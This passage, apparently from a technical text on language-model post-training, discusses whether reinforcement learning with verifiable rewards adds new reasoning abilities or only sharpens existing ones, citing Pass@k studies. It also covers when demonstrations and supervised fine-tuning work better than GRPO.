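A model trained on its own answers also inherits the base model's weaknesses. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 64 samples has a 94% chance ($0.999^{64}$) of containing no correct answer, and such a group gives GRPO no learning signal. After ten groups of 64, there is still a 53% chance that the model has not produced a correct answer.

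Training can also make the model worse at such problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the problems a model stops solving during reinforcement learning are mostly ones the base model rarely solves. Repeated sampling from the base model would find a solution, but the group of samples drawn for each problem in training usually doesn't include one. Meanwhile, updates on other problems keep changing the model, without any reward for keeping the rare solution.

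In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested how much the starting success rate matters. The task was to apply two to four operations in sequence to a five-digit string, where each operation either rotates the string or adds three to its first digit. Three small models first learned each operation separately, with near-perfect accuracy. Some versions then trained on 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the two. All versions then received the same GRPO training. Each cell gives accuracy on new combinations before and after GRPO.

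| Training before GRPO | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate operations only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The two Qwen models could perform both operations but never produced a correct combination for GRPO to reward. Gemma did learn to combine them. Qu found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough to start the learning.

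The limit therefore depends on the reward and the other training problems as well as on the base model. Practice on problems the model can sometimes solve may help it learn to solve harder ones, and partial credit may help too. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that a response's probability under the base model strongly affects how easily the model learns it, but a sufficiently dense and correct reward can teach behaviour the base model almost never shows.

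### Does reinforcement learning teach new abilities?

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers, adds abilities or only brings out existing ones. The dispute is about which problems a model can solve in a practical number of attempts, which researchers usually measure with Pass@k. The number of attempts has to be limited because a softmax gives every finite text some probability, so the base model could produce any correct answer if it had unlimited attempts.

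Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that RLVR only brings out existing abilities. They compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. With 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in one mathematics benchmark than its trained version.

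Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one benchmark, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's reasoning, though that test used only two problems.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued the opposite in *ProRL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more kinds of task, including logic puzzles. They also periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current model, so that the penalty didn't tie it to the original base for the whole run. They reported that on some tasks the base model failed however many times they sampled it, while the trained model always succeeded. They suggested that RLVR appears to add little mainly in areas such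 as mathematics, where base models have already had a lot of training.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, retested the ProRL models in *The Invisible Leash?* with up to 16,384 attempts per question. On one hard graph-colouring task, the trained model succeeded on 96% of first attempts and the base model on 12%, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts shown.

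Across about 3,400 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the base model never solved, and failed on 175 that the base model solved. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a question that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts may or may not be counted as solved. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so the ProRL model gained some abilities but lost access to more solutions than it gained.

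As of late 2026, researchers haven't settled whether reinforcement learning widens the range of problems a model can solve. Several now think the answer depends on the problem and on the stage of training, but they disagree about which stage widens the range. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) finds that early training can narrow it and that longer training can widen it. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 (the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts) rose early and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept improving.

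Two studies from November 2026 find both effects within one model. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) reports that training an image model at first mostly made its existing skills more reliable, and later let it succeed on some prompts where the base model never had.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, connect the dispute with forgetting. They divided mathematics problems by difficulty and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on different groups. Training on all the problems lowered Pass@128 on three benchmarks by 0.9 to 5.1 points, while training only on hard ones changed it by −0.9 to +1.1 points. When they made the hard-only run four times as long, the model solved more and more problems that the base model had never solved. But it also forgot easy ones, and overall Pass@128 fell. In this experiment, the model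 gained new abilities but lost some of those that staying close to the base model protects.

Other recent results mostly concern problems that the base model can already sometimes solve. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to competition problems, but used the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Starting the base model's solutions with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, was enough to raise accuracy to 13.2%. Much of the gain from training evidently came from a small number of token choices that led the base model to use skills it already had.

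Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, also conclude that RLVR only makes existing solutions more likely. In their run, accuracy on one attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. The model could already solve most of the problems before training, which supports their conclusion for those problems, but the rise at 256 attempts is, if anything, evidence that RLVR slightly widened the range of problems it can solve.

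On this evidence, RLVR mainly makes the model more reliable on problems the base model already solves occasionally. It can also produce solutions that the base model doesn't find in thousands of attempts, but it needs some reward to start from. The model often loses other solutions during training.

### When distant demonstrations are better

Demonstrations are the better choice when the base model almost never succeeds. At a success rate of 0.1%, one demonstration saves about 1,000 attempts. Any method that solves the task must then move the model far from the base model, since the nearest perfect policy is 6.9 nats from it.

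A few demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning may be enough to extend the range of problems a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured how many attempts a model needed for each problem, then chose 10 that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it didn't solve in 256. A teacher model wrote solutions to these, and the model trained on them briefly with SFT before GRPO. After three rounds of this, Pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base model's, averaged over five models. GRPO without the demonstrations lowered it by 0.5 points.

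SFT alone can also widen the range of problems a model solves. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's long solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. Wu and colleagues compared SFT with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using the same 7-billion-parameter base model and dataset. On one mathematics benchmark, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and SFT scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, SFT reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%. The SFT model had more information than the DAPO model because it learned from written solutions, although supplying that extra information is the usual reason for using demonstrations.

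Demonstrations also help when the base model's correct answers have a fault that the reward doesn't measure. If a developer wants the model to complete the square, the move of 3.00 nats from the base model is intended. Changing the reward would also work if a program can recognise the preferred method and the model uses it often enough to learn from.

The number of demonstrations needed varies between models, even on the same task. In Qu's experiment, Gemma reached 96% accuracy with 300 combined examples, and GRPO then added only 3 points. Qwen2.5 reached 19% with the same examples, and GRPO raised it to 87%.
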